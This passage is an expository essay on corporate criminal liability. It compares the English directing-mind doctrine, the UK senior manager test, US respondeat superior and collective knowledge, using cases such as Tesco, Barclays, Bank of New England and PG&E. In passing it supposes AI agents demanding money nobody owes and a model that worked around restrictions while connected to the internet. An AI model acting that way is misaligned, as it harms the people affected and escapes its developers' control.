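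Supporters of the narrower rule argue that managers can stop only what they know about or have reason to know about, so punishing the company for anything else deters nobody. Congress never adopted the narrower rule, and sources disagree about how many states did. Thomas writes that most states adopted it, whereas Tigar, writing in 1990, found that the Code's wide acceptance had not extended to these provisions. Several states took the Code's wording but added language that brought it closer to the federal rule, so Thomas and Tigar may disagree partly about how to count those states.

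### England's directing mind

English judges took the narrower approach further. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided the year before the Portland hotel case, a supermarket was displaying a poster for cut-price washing powder after the cut-price packs had run out. The store manager did not notice, and a customer had to pay full price. Advertising goods at less than their real price was an offence, but a trader had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was another person's fault. Tesco said this person was its own store manager.

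The prosecution replied that the manager was part of Tesco, so he could not be somebody else. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, sided with Tesco, holding that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not the company for this purpose. Tesco had a system for supervising its shops, and the people who ran the company had not been careless.

*Tesco* concerned an offence that required no guilty mind, but the Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) treats it as the leading authority on the identification doctrine for crimes that do require one. The judge in the Herald trial applied the same doctrine. The directing mind is normally the board and the senior officers who manage the company. It can also include someone to whom the board has given "full discretion to act independently of instructions from them", a phrase from *Tesco* quoted in Mondaq's *Reforming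 corporate criminal liability*.

In both the Portland and supermarket cases, a fairly junior employee departed from what the company wanted. The American company was guilty and the English one was not. The English result seems fairer in a case like *Tesco*, where the company had taken care. But the identification doctrine would equally protect a company whose directors took no care, provided that none of them personally committed the crime.

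In 1995 the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, tried to make the rule more flexible in *Meridian Global Funds Management v Securities Commission*, a New Zealand case. Meridian managed investment funds, and its chief investment officer and another manager had used them to buy a large stake in a listed company. New Zealand law required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew they held it. The two managers knew about the stake, but the board did not.

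Lord Hoffmann, giving the court's judgment, held that judges should ask whose knowledge a particular statute was meant to cover, rather than search every company for a single directing mind. A disclosure law would be useless if a company could avoid its duty by having a board that paid no attention, so the knowledge of the person who made the investment had to count as the company's. The company had therefore known about the stake and broken the law.

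Lord Hoffmann's approach makes sense, but a prosecutor can't be sure whose state of mind will count until a court has interpreted the statute. For ordinary crimes such as fraud, English courts generally kept looking for the directing mind.

### Why large companies were safer

The prosecution of Barclays showed how few people might qualify. During the 2008 financial crisis, the bank raised £4.4 billion from investors and then another £6.8 billion, according to the judgment in *SFO v Barclays PLC and others* (2018). The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud, alleged that the bank had disguised extra fees to Qatari investors as payment for advice. In June 2017, after a five-year investigation, it charged the bank, its parent company and four executives.

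The two companies asked the court to throw out the charges against them. They argued that even if everything the SFO alleged was true, the law could not attribute any of it to the bank. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the bank, reports that Mr Justice Jay accepted this argument in full, although he called it "remarkably ambitious". Lord Justice Davis refused to revive the case in October 2018.

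The executives whose conduct was in question included the chief executive and the finance director. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate crime the directing mind and will of a company* (2020), the courts found that even these two were not the bank's directing mind and will in the circumstances. The board and one of its committees had kept the final decision on the fundraising. The two men could negotiate the deals but did not have full discretion over them.

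Courts later acquitted all four executives charged alongside the bank, so Barclays might well have avoided conviction under a broader rule too. The ruling still alarmed prosecutors. If a chief executive who needs the board's approval is not the directing mind, then almost no individual in a well-run bank is, because good governance partly means requiring people to seek approval.

The doctrine is easier to apply to a small firm. If a building company's two directors make all its decisions, one who signs a false invoice is plainly its directing mind. The first English company convicted of manslaughter, OLL Ltd in 1994, ran a small outdoor activity centre, and its managing director was also found guilty. The law firm Paul Hastings, in *Spotlight expansion of corporate criminal liability under the economic crime* (2023), reports the common complaint that the rule made large corporations very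 difficult to prosecute and small ones easier targets. The rule also gave large companies a bad incentive, since directors could protect the company by staying out of its risky activities.

### The senior manager test

In 2022 the Law Commission offered the government several options for reform. One was to attribute the crimes of senior management to the company. The Commission took this idea partly from Canadian law and partly from the Corporate Manslaughter Act of 2007 (*The Law Commission and corporate crime*, Solicitors Journal). Parliament adopted a version of this option in two stages.

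If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within "the actual or apparent scope of their authority", the organisation commits it too. This rule is in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which applies to every offence in the United Kingdom, with a narrow exception for conduct that happens entirely abroad. On 29 June 2026 it replaced section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which took effect on 26 December 2023 and covered only a list of economic crimes, including fraud and false accounting.

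The statute defines a senior manager as an individual who "plays a significant role in" either deciding how "the whole or a substantial part" of the organisation's activities should be run, or "the managing or organising" of those activities. The wording in the 2023 Act was "actual managing", and Parliament dropped "actual" in 2026, probably without changing much.

A person's influence matters more than their job title. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), thinks regional managers, heads of business divisions and senior project managers could qualify. The chief executive of Barclays would, but a Tesco store manager probably would not, because one shop is not a substantial part of a national chain.

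A company can be guilty even if nobody authorised the crime. Osborne Clarke reads the test as requiring only that the act was of a kind that the manager had authority to do or that people in that post ordinarily do. A finance director who lies about the company's accounts meets it, because reporting on the accounts is part of the job. Under section 250, the manager also need not have meant to benefit the company. If a senior manager diverts company money into a private account, the company could be guilty of a fraud against itself. The UK test is stricter than the American rule about who can make a company guilty, but it makes companies liable for more by not requiring an intent to benefit them.

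According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a note by another law firm, the extension beyond economic crime covers offences such as pollution, destroying evidence, unlawfully obtaining personal data and breaking into computers, where a senior manager commits or directs them. The wording also covers assault, if the manager was using the authority of the post. Yet Parliament passed the section without amendment and it attracted few headlines, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

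It is uncertain how far the courts will take this. As of July 2026, two and a half years after the 2023 test took effect, prosecutors had not brought any cases under it. No court has yet had to decide what counts as a "substantial part" of a company's activities, or how far a manager's apparent authority extends.

### Why good precautions are no defence

Under section 250, a company is guilty if a senior manager commits a crime. Hargreaves (2026) stresses in *Section 250* that the quality of its compliance programme makes no difference, so a company that trains its staff and checks their work carefully is still guilty.

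Reasonable precautions are no defence for a company under section 250, because the section attributes the manager's offence to the company. Once the prosecution has proved that the manager was guilty and was acting within the authority of the post, it has nothing left to prove about the company. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the company's wrong is its own failure to stop somebody else, so it can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

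The logic is easiest to accept when the guilty person really does run the company. A sole director who commits fraud can't complain that the company had forbidden it, since any such instruction would have come from the director. The logic is much less persuasive when a regional manager hides a crime from a careful board. In that case the company did try to stop somebody else, but the law doesn't treat the manager as separate from the company.

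Compliance still matters before trial. Prosecutors have to decide whether a case is in the public interest, and Osborne Clarke notes that their guidance treats an effective compliance programme as a factor against prosecution. Prosecutors can also offer deferred prosecution agreements, which let a company avoid conviction by meeting conditions such as paying a penalty and reforming itself, but these remain mostly limited to economic crimes. So a company accused of one of the offences that section 250 newly covers will usually have to plead guilty, fight the case or persuade the prosecutor to drop it.

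### The case for a broad rule

The American rule is simple to apply. Jurors have to decide whether an employee committed a crime on the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Unlike the judges in the Barclays case, they don't need to study the company's committees to find out who had full discretion over what. Directors also can't protect the company by arranging not to know about the crime.

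The other main argument is that if any employee's crime can make the company guilty, its owners have a reason to supervise everyone. Tigar thinks people improvise many business decisions, choosing whatever causes them the least trouble. He rejects the assumption behind the Model Penal Code that senior managers weigh the gains from a crime against the risk of being caught. When oil spills from a well, whether a junior manager thinks first of cleaning it up or of legal shortcuts will depend on the company's culture. Broad liability gives top management a reason to build the right culture.

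Tigar notes from his experience as a defence lawyer that under a narrow rule, a company that pleads guilty admits that its top managers were involved, and shareholders may then sue those managers. The broad rule makes cases easier to settle, because the company can plead guilty without admitting this and can sometimes negotiate to spare individuals from prosecution. These settlements may not be just, however, since the managers who negotiate the plea may be the people it protects.

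A serious problem with the argument from incentives is that a company that checks on its employees is more likely to discover a crime, and under respondeat superior the discovery counts against it. A company that doesn't check is equally guilty if a crime occurs, but it hasn't produced evidence against itself. The rule could therefore discourage the supervision it is supposed to encourage, unless prosecutors reward companies for reporting what they find.

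### Too broad and too narrow

Thomas accepts that objection and agrees with the critics that respondeat superior is too broad. A company can be guilty of a rogue employee's crime even if it did everything it could to prevent the crime, and sometimes even if it was the victim. But he thinks the American legal system has adapted to this. White-collar crimes often require a mens rea that is hard to prove. Since the late 1990s, federal prosecutors have followed published guidelines under which they consider how far the organisation itself was to blame. Large companies also have excellent lawyers, and prosecutors hesitate to bring a case that might destroy the company.

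Thomas thinks the larger problem is that the rule is also too narrow. It fails when people in an organisation each commit a different part of a crime, and when nobody can separate out what each person did. Such cases are to be expected, because companies exist to combine many people's work into something none of them could produce alone, and a company that does this well will combine their wrongs in the same way.

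Thomas's main claim is that the rule works worst where the organisation is most to blame. Respondeat superior easily makes a company liable when a single salesman lies for a bonus, though the wrong is largely his. But it may not make the company liable at all when its targets, forms and divisions of labour lead hundreds of people to mislead customers without quite knowing it, and the wrong is largely the company's. Thomas cites psychological research finding that people blame organisations most readily in this second situation.

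People's readiness to blame a company does not prove that it deserves blame, and Velasquez would say that they are speaking loosely. It is also unclear how often the gap lets a guilty company escape conviction. The federal rule covers every employee, so prosecutors have many possible culprits in a firm of ten thousand people, and a large-scale wrong will often have involved somebody who understood it. Thomas opens his article with Theranos, the blood-testing company that lied about what its machines could do. A jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud the year after the article appeared.

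But his argument about remedies is strong. Prosecutors can decline to use a broad rule when they think it would produce an unjust result, but they can't stretch a rule that is too narrow. Thomas also thinks that the need for a guilty individual distorts the cases that go ahead. Prosecutors rely on companies to investigate themselves, which gives prosecutors and managers a shared interest in finding a culprit low in the hierarchy. Prosecutors also bring a disproportionate share of their cases against very small firms, where one person is more likely to have done everything. The usual explanation for that pattern in England was the search for a directing mind, but the pattern also exists in the United States, where the law doesn't require one.

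### The one person that every version needs

If each person in the following situations were guilty of a crime that requires intent, and had acted partly for the company, whether the company was also guilty would depend on which rule applied.

| Who committed the crime | US federal rule | English directing mind | UK senior manager test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent of one hotel in a chain | Guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
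| The manager of one supermarket among hundreds | Guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| A chief executive who needed the board's approval for the deal | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Nobody, because different people supplied different elements | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The bottom row is the Herald problem, which a century of argument about rank has not solved. Suppose an engineer at a boiler company knows that a safety valve fails in cold weather. A sales director who has never heard of the fault assures customers that the boiler is safe in any weather. Fraud requires someone to make a false statement dishonestly. Neither employee did, because the engineer told customers nothing and the director believed the statement. The company would not be guilty under any of these rules, even if both employees were on the board.

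If the engineer had deliberately given the director the false assurance to pass on, the engineer would be guilty of fraud, and an American court could attribute that fraud to the company. An English court could do the same if the engineer were a senior manager. Prosecutors would not have to convict the engineer first, just as the hotel manager in Portland was acquitted and his employer was still convicted. But they would have to prove that a single person was guilty of the whole crime.

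Thomas expects this to become harder as companies leave more decisions to machine learning. No employee is guilty at the debt collector whose AI agents demand money that nobody owes, so the company has no guilt to borrow unless the law lets an AI agent take the place of a guilty employee.

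## Adding up what employees know

At the boiler company from the last section, an engineer knows that the valve fails in cold weather, and a sales director promises customers that it is safe. The company escapes a fraud conviction because neither employee is guilty alone. The American doctrine of collective knowledge goes part of the way towards convicting it by pooling what employees know. The company would then know both that the valve fails and that its director has called it safe. But fraud also requires an intent to deceive, and courts have mostly refused to infer that intent by combining what several innocent people knew. The leading case concerns a Boston bank and a customer who wanted large amounts of cash.

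### James McDonough's withdrawals

In the early 1980s an American bank had to notify the federal government within fifteen days of any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Wilfully failing to do so was a crime, and it was a felony if the failures formed a pattern involving more than $100,000 within twelve months.

According to Judge Bownes's opinion in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), James McDonough had been a regular customer of one branch since 1978 and withdrew large sums several times a month. On each of 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he made out two to four cheques to cash, each for less than $10,000, and handed them all to one teller, who gave him a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

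In the court's account, one teller handed over the whole sum each time, but later writers often get this wrong. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019) describes separate tellers who each cashed some of the cheques and another employee who knew the reporting rule but not the transactions. Connor Elliott's law review essay *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* also says McDonough used a different teller for each cheque. If different tellers had cashed the cheques, nobody at the bank would have known there was anything to report, and the court could have convicted the bank only by pooling what several people knew.

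The bank therefore had to argue that, legally, several cheques under $10,000 amounted to several small transactions, which it had no duty to report. Bownes replied that the regulations defined a transaction as a "physical transfer of currency from one person to another", and McDonough had received the cash in a single bundle.

Prosecutors had charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella. The trial judge ordered an acquittal on a charge that all four had conspired to hide the withdrawals. The jury then acquitted McDonough and both head tellers of the remaining charges, and convicted the bank on 31 counts.

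### What the trial judge told the jury

To convict the bank of acting wilfully, the jury had to find that the bank knew about the reporting requirement and had a specific intent to break the law. The judge gave the jurors two ways to find each of these.

The judge told the jurors that the bank knew of the requirement if any one employee had learned on the job that a customer using several cheques still needed a report. Alternatively, they could treat the bank as an institution, in which case "its knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If employee A knew one part of the requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The judge was inviting the jury to add up what employees knew about the law, and there was no need to add up McDonough's cash.

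The jury could find that the bank acted wilfully if one employee had, or if its failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge told jurors to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law and check that they followed it, how it had responded to warnings, and whether it had carried out its own policies.

On appeal, the bank complained that the knowledge instruction let the jury convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". Bownes answered that companies divide up knowledge as well as work, and that in a large company the instruction was "not only proper but necessary". As for indifference, the Supreme Court had already accepted that a person can wilfully break a regulatory statute by disregarding it and being indifferent to its requirements.

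His first answer doesn't fully address the complaint. Large companies scatter information, which is a good reason to want some rule about it, but this doesn't show that a company with bad internal communications knows things. Critics have made the same complaint about the doctrine ever since.

### The head teller and the good customer

Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she had learned from Murphy that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. She also said that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed her, one employee had both the knowledge and the intent, and the bank was guilty under ordinary respondeat superior. Murphy's acquittal didn't prevent this, any more than the hotel manager's did in Portland. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) concludes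 that the appeal court seemingly relied on Murphy, despite what it had written about collective knowledge.

That may go slightly too far, because Wong described one occasion while the jury convicted on 31, and Bownes also relied on evidence about the branch as a whole. A memo of May 1983 had instructed all branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual contained a similar instruction, and an auditor had discussed the duty with both head tellers. Staff speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was splitting his cheques to avoid a report. In August 1984 the branch manager and a head teller learned that investigators were looking into McDonough and that his withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report the latest withdrawal on time but did not. Bownes thought a jury could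 find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether they should be filing reports.

So the verdict could have rested on Murphy's intent or on the bank's indifference. Although the case made the idea of collective knowledge famous, adding up what employees knew probably mattered least to the verdict, because several people at the branch already knew the whole rule.

### What can be added and what cannot

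The doctrine is easy to state exactly. If *K*₁ is everything the first employee knows through the job, *K*₂ everything the second knows, and so on up to *Kₙ*, the company knows

*K*₁ ∪ *K*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Kₙ*,

the union of all those sets. A union contains only what was already in at least one of the sets, which limits the doctrine more than people tend to notice. Diamantis gives an example that is close to what many people think happened in Boston. One teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500. A teller at another branch knows that a customer, who happens to be the same person, withdrew $5,500. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. The union contains these three facts, but it doesn't contain the fact that a report is due, because nobody has worked that out.

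To convict this bank, a court must attribute to it a conclusion as well as the facts. Diamantis thinks courts have been doing this without admitting it, or perhaps without noticing. The difficulty is deciding which conclusions to attribute. A company that knows everything that follows from everything its staff know is logically omniscient, and no person could meet that standard. His reading of the Boston case depends on his mistaken version of the facts, but the distinction between having information and knowing what follows from it is still sound without that case.

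Nyquist and colleagues use another example to show the limits of aggregation. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows there is a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime if the defendant does it knowingly and wilfully.

| | Employee A | Employee B | The company, after adding up |
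|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the certificate says | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knows that there is a conflict | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knows that the certificate is false | No | No | Only if the court also draws the inference |
| Means to deceive the agency | No | No | No |

Under respondeat superior the company is not guilty, since neither employee knowingly made a false statement. Aggregation alone changes the first two rows, and it needs only a little more to change the third. To convict, a court would also have to change the last row by holding that a company with all this knowledge must have meant to deceive. This step is called collective intent, the claim that employees who each lacked intent can together give the company intent.

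We can usually infer intent from knowledge when one person has all of it. If one person had known about both the conflict and the certificate and had signed anyway, we would infer a lie, because the signer would have seen that one contradicted the other. When A and B each know only one of the facts, nobody has seen the contradiction and signed regardless. *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017) describes sufficient knowledge as mainly a question of quantity and sufficient intent as a question of quality. Pieces of knowledge can add up to a larger piece, but A's intention to fill in a form correctly stays innocent whatever we add to it.

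List and Pettit's theory of group agents doesn't help here either, because it relies on a procedure that turns the members' views into the group's own. No procedure in this company brought A's fact and B's fact together. The same would be true of an AI developer where one team knew that a model worked around restrictions and another knew that it was connected to the internet. Under this doctrine, the developer would know both facts, but that would not mean the developer intended a break-in.

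### Where the courts stopped

The idea came from trucking cases. Federal rules required trucking companies to limit their drivers' hours, keep driving logs and keep impaired drivers off the road. In a large company, the dispatcher, the clerk and the manager might each see only part of a violation. In *Riss & Company v. United States* (1958), a case about drivers' hours, the court held that a company acted wilfully if it deliberately disregarded the statute or was "plainly indifferent to its requirements". The passage that Bownes later quoted comes from *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.* (1974), where the court wrote that a company can't plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had all the information. T.I.M.E.-D.C.'s employees had known between them that violations were occurring, and the company did nothing about them.

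In these cases, pooled knowledge did support a finding of wilful crime, but the reasoning doesn't always apply. The law required the trucking company to act. A company that knows it isn't doing what the law requires, and carries on, is disregarding its duty, and the court counted disregard as wilfulness. Employee A's company had no comparable duty that it was knowingly failing to perform.

Outside that setting, courts have mostly allowed employees' knowledge to be added together, but not their intent. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a case about a conspiracy to defraud the government, the judge agreed that the bank had the collective knowledge of its employees, but wrote that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". At least one person acting for the bank therefore had to have intended to join the conspiracy. In *First Equity v. Standard & Poor's* (1988), a civil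 case, the court held that a company has a culpable state of mind only if an individual in it does. An appeal court made the same distinction in a 1996 case against Air France, citing *Bank of New England* itself to show that wilfulness depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees.

In two civil cases under the False Claims Act, the statute against cheating the US government, courts went further and doubted whether employees' knowledge should be added up at all. The example of A and B is loosely based on one of them, a 2003 suit against Westinghouse Savannah River, in which the court rejected an instruction that would have let jurors cobble together pieces of "innocent" knowledge. In a 2010 case against Science Applications International, another appeal court called collective knowledge "an inappropriate basis" for proving a guilty state of mind under the Act. It objected that a company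 could owe triple damages because of scraps of information held by officials who might never have had contact with each other.

But neither court wanted to reward companies for keeping their staff uninformed. The Westinghouse court declined to require that a single employee both know the truth and make the false claim. It warned that such a rule would lead companies to set up separate offices whose staff only signed certifications. The Science Applications court accepted that a contractor whose structure kept it from learning the truth might have acted in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The courts were therefore willing to blame a company for how it had arranged its information, but not merely because the information existed somewhere within it.

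Not every decision fits this pattern. In *Louisiana Power and Light v. United Gas Pipe Line* (1986), the judge said that an employee must have had the specific intent to defraud, then found fraud because the company had failed to see obvious truths, without discussing what any particular employee intended. In 1997, the New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld a college fraternity's conviction for acting recklessly over underage drinking, based on what its members collectively knew. Massachusetts courts allow aggregation when a crime requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness.

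Writers disagree about how many courts accept collective knowledge. Elliott says most federal appeal circuits have adopted it, while Diamantis calls most of them unfriendly to it. They can disagree because judges often mention the doctrine without having to decide a case on it. Many crimes that require knowledge also require some further intent, and if a prosecutor finds an employee with that intent, the same employee usually has the knowledge too.

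### The San Bruno pipeline explosion

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. In 2014 prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with 27 violations of the Pipeline Safety Act and with obstructing the federal investigation.

A violation of the Act was a crime only if it was knowing and wilful. The prosecutor had told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could charge PG&E based on what all its employees did, without finding any single employee whose guilt could be attributed to the company. PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined the intent of different employees to prove wilfulness.

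The judge refused to dismiss the charges in December 2015. According to Nyquist and colleagues, he denied that the prosecutor's instruction invited jurors to "aggregate innocent pieces of information". Following the trucking cases, he reasoned that PG&E had a legal duty to operate its pipelines safely, and that if its employees collectively knew of the duty and disregarded it, the company could be said to have disregarded it wilfully. The standard he applied was also lenient towards the prosecution, because a court may dismiss charges over a mistake in grand jury proceedings only if the mistake harmed the defendant.

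On 9 August 2016, the jury convicted PG&E of five safety violations and of obstruction. Many lawyers saw the verdict as a breakthrough for collective intent. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) reported that the government had won without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, called it the first case in decades in which a court had held a company liable for a wilful crime on a theory of collective intent (*What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*). Solow thought the trial judge had let the jury infer wilfulness from the company's legal duty.

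The trial judge's final instruction on wilfulness was narrower. As Nyquist and colleagues point out, he told the jury that it could find PG&E wilful only if a particular employee had acted wilfully. The broad version had gone to the grand jury, which only had to decide whether to charge. If the trial jurors followed their instructions, they must have concluded that at least one person at PG&E had knowingly disregarded the safety rules, although prosecutors had put only the company on trial. The Justice Department said the evidence showed that PG&E knew its pipeline records were inaccurate or incomplete and did not correct them. As part of the sentence, the court ordered PG&E to set up a compliance and ethics programme and to spend up to $3 million on advertisements telling the public about its crimes.

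Nyquist and colleagues identify three features that confine the 2015 ruling and the trucking cases behind it:

- A regulation placed a positive duty on the company, such as keeping records or testing pipes.
- Courts had interpreted "wilfully" in that kind of statute to include reckless disregard or plain indifference, which is less than an intent to break the law.
- The facts pointed to deliberate disregard, and not just to an innocent or negligent mistake.

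The narrow reading by Nyquist and her colleagues fits what the courts did, though it also suits the companies they represent as defence lawyers. Ordinary fraud lacks the first two features. The boiler company's sales director broke no duty to test valves, and a person cannot defraud a customer by being indifferent to paperwork.

The theory also came up outside safety regulation, in the same federal district, when prosecutors accused FedEx of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. In April 2016 the judge rejected FedEx's argument that the charges should be dismissed because of the grand jury instructions. Crudo and Schalkwyk read the ruling as the first use of collective intent in a criminal case about a non-regulatory offence. But the judge also found that FedEx had not shown that the instructions endorsed collective intent, and the prosecutors seem to have understood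 them as covering only knowledge. The case ended before the judge had to decide how to instruct the trial jury, so it settled very little.

### The Justice Department steps back

In June 2025 the Justice Department issued new guidelines for enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which forbids bribing foreign officials. The department told prosecutors to concentrate on criminal misconduct by individuals and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said in a speech the next day that this ruled out "collective knowledge theories" in FCPA cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025*.

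In December 2025 Galeotti and Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, said more generally that prosecutors should not normally pursue a company for a crime unless the evidence would also support charges against a person whose conduct counts as the company's. Galeotti accepted that there might be exceptions, but stressed that the department did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff.

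The practical change may be small, because courts had already refused most of what the department was giving up. In March 2026, Nyquist and colleagues thought the statements could mean prosecutors become less willing to argue for collective intent in settlement talks or in court. They warned companies against relaxing, because a later administration can reverse the policy while old conduct is still open to prosecution, and the states are free to ignore it. Prosecutors might also argue that a company's policies show a guilty state of mind, or treat internal barriers to information as deliberate.

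The policy also requires more than the law does. A jury convicted PG&E with no individual on trial, but under the December 2025 approach prosecutors would normally have wanted an individual defendant as well.

### Three proposed repairs

Most scholars who dislike the broad version of collective knowledge still accept that it addresses a real problem. Diamantis argues that under respondeat superior alone, a company has a reason to leave information scattered, because a prosecutor then can't find one employee who knew enough. Unlimited collective knowledge creates the opposite problem. A company treated as knowing every fact its employees know, and whatever follows from those facts, has to spend heavily on collecting and processing them, even where this prevents little crime.

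**Wilful blindness.** In a 1997 article, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein called the broad reading of *Bank of New England* "a frightening bedtime story". They argued that the courts in that case and its predecessors had implicitly relied on wilful blindness. The Supreme Court has since defined a wilfully blind person as one who believes a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. On Hagemann and Grinstein's reading, a jury may add up what a company's employees know only if the company was avoiding learning what that knowledge amounted to.

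**Effort and obviousness.** Diamantis would treat a company as knowing what its employees know on the job, plus any conclusion that follows from it and is not too "distant". A conclusion is more distant the more effort it takes to reach and the less obvious it is. He measures effort by the cost of an information system that would put the conclusion in front of an employee, and obviousness by the proportion of similar companies whose systems would produce it. To keep this from becoming a negligence test, he requires that the conclusion take relatively little effort and that a large majority of similar companies would have reached it.

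Elliott borrows from management cybernetics, the study of how large organisations regulate themselves. An organisation's operations produce far more information than its managers can read, so its regulating system discards most of it and reacts to the rest. A thermostat does the same when it reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold". Elliott would ask whether a company's regulating system could take in the kinds of information the law required the company to act on. If it couldn't, Elliott would have the judge let the jury add up what employees knew, as evidence that the company had the information it needed but had not built a system to use it.

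Two cases from this literature separate the tests fairly well. In Elliott's example, a tax preparer's employee unknowingly submits a false return while a colleague who knew the figures were wrong is off sick. In Diamantis's, a gas company's lawyers know the safety standards and its field staff know how the pipeline is being run. The two departments used to talk to each other, until an executive worried about criminal liability stopped them. Diamantis adds a variation in which the executives see that the departments need a link but think it too expensive.

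| | Colleague off sick | Executive cuts the link to avoid liability | Executives think a link too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited collective knowledge | Company knows | Company knows | Company knows |
| Wilful blindness | Does not know | Probably knows | Does not know, unless someone suspected what the link would reveal |
| Effort and obviousness | Knows, if such a firm could cheaply have caught the error and most would have | Knows, if a link is cheap and most pipeline companies have one | Same as for the deliberate cut |
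| Control system | Jury may not add, if the firm's practice is normally sound | Jury may add | Jury may add |

Wilful blindness gives the most natural answers in the first two columns. Nobody at the tax firm avoided anything, and the gas executive plainly did. Diamantis objects that the ordinary doctrine covers people who keep themselves ignorant, whereas this executive kept other people ignorant. That looks fixable, since Solow would let prosecutors charge the company for the executive's deliberate act of making it blind, and the judges in the Science Applications case reasoned similarly. Elliott objects that the employees already have the knowledge, so the company would have to know what it was doing and avoid knowing it at the same time. But a company can, without contradiction, know two facts and take care that nobody puts them together.

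The wilful blindness test can miss a dangerously ignorant company (third column). If the company is ignorant because its managers were stingy or incompetent, and nobody suspected anything in particular, the test finds no knowledge.

The test of effort and obviousness can cover that company. Under this test, the bank with two $5,500 withdrawals would count as knowing that a report was due if nearly every similar bank had a computer that added up a customer's withdrawals, but not if such a system were rare and expensive. Diamantis expected automation and AI to make this sort of checking cheaper, and companies therefore to count as knowing more over time.

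But the test takes no account of why a message failed to arrive. Suppose the tax firm has the same excellent system for flagging errors as all its rivals, and the sick colleague just hadn't used it yet. The effort is low because the system is already there, and the conclusion is obvious because every rival has one too. The firm would then count as knowing that the return was false, only because one employee was ill. The test can also protect the executive who cuts the link between lawyers and engineers. If most of the industry keeps them apart, the conclusion isn't obvious, and the executive's motive doesn't count. P&O made a similar defence at the Herald trial, that nobody else in the trade had seen the danger either.

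The test also probably doesn't measure knowledge. Someone who could easily have added two numbers but didn't has been careless, and still doesn't know the sum. Diamantis replies that criminal law already treats some states of mind, such as wilful blindness, as equivalent to knowledge, and that failing to draw a very easy conclusion can be just as culpable. That may be true of a company that chose not to look, but it is harder to accept for one that never thought to look, because that fits the Model Penal Code's description of negligence.

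Elliott's test handles the sick colleague best, because it excuses a lapse that was out of line with how the firm normally worked. It also considers more than written rules, which matters more in his leading example, the Bank of New England, than he realises. The bank's memo and manual both told staff to combine a customer's transactions, but staff at one branch failed 31 times to report McDonough. Elliott thinks the rules were badly designed and reacted only to single transactions above $10,000, when they were adequate on paper and nobody enforced them. The bank still fails his test, because he asks how a company usually carries out its policies.

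His test is easiest to use where a regulation specifies what a company must watch for, as with cash reports or pipeline records. For a general crime such as fraud, he suggests looking at what other companies in the industry do, how often the same kind of crime went uncaught, and how easily the company could have caught it. This repeats much of Diamantis's test and has the same problem with industries where every company is careless.

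Elliott does avoid the puzzle about corporate minds, but only because he no longer uses collective knowledge to prove that a company has a mental state like a person's. In the boiler company's case, his jury would hear whether reports of failing valves ever reached the people who wrote the sales material, and whether anyone had made it their job to check. The answers might show that the company was very badly run, but they would not show that anyone there meant to deceive a customer, which the crime of fraud still requires.

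## Fault in the organisation itself

The boiler company in the last section was badly run, but nobody there meant to deceive a customer. If a legislature wants courts to be able to convict such a company, it has to base guilt on the organisation itself rather than on a guilty employee. One way is to make bad management itself the crime, which has led to dozens of convictions. Another is to treat the way a company works as its state of mind. Scholars have written a great deal about this second approach, but it has led to almost no convictions.

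### Adding up carelessness

Section 12.4 of Australia's Criminal Code applies to federal crimes that require only negligence. Even if no employee was negligent enough to be guilty, the company can be guilty if its conduct is negligent "when viewed as a whole". The court decides this by adding together what any number of employees did. Prosecutors can point to inadequate management or supervision, or to inadequate systems for getting information to the people who needed it. *12.4 Negligence*, from the Attorney-General's Department's official guide for lawyers, explains that the conduct must fall far short of reasonable care and involve a high risk. The court compares the company with a reasonable company, so the limited abilities of its staff are no excuse.

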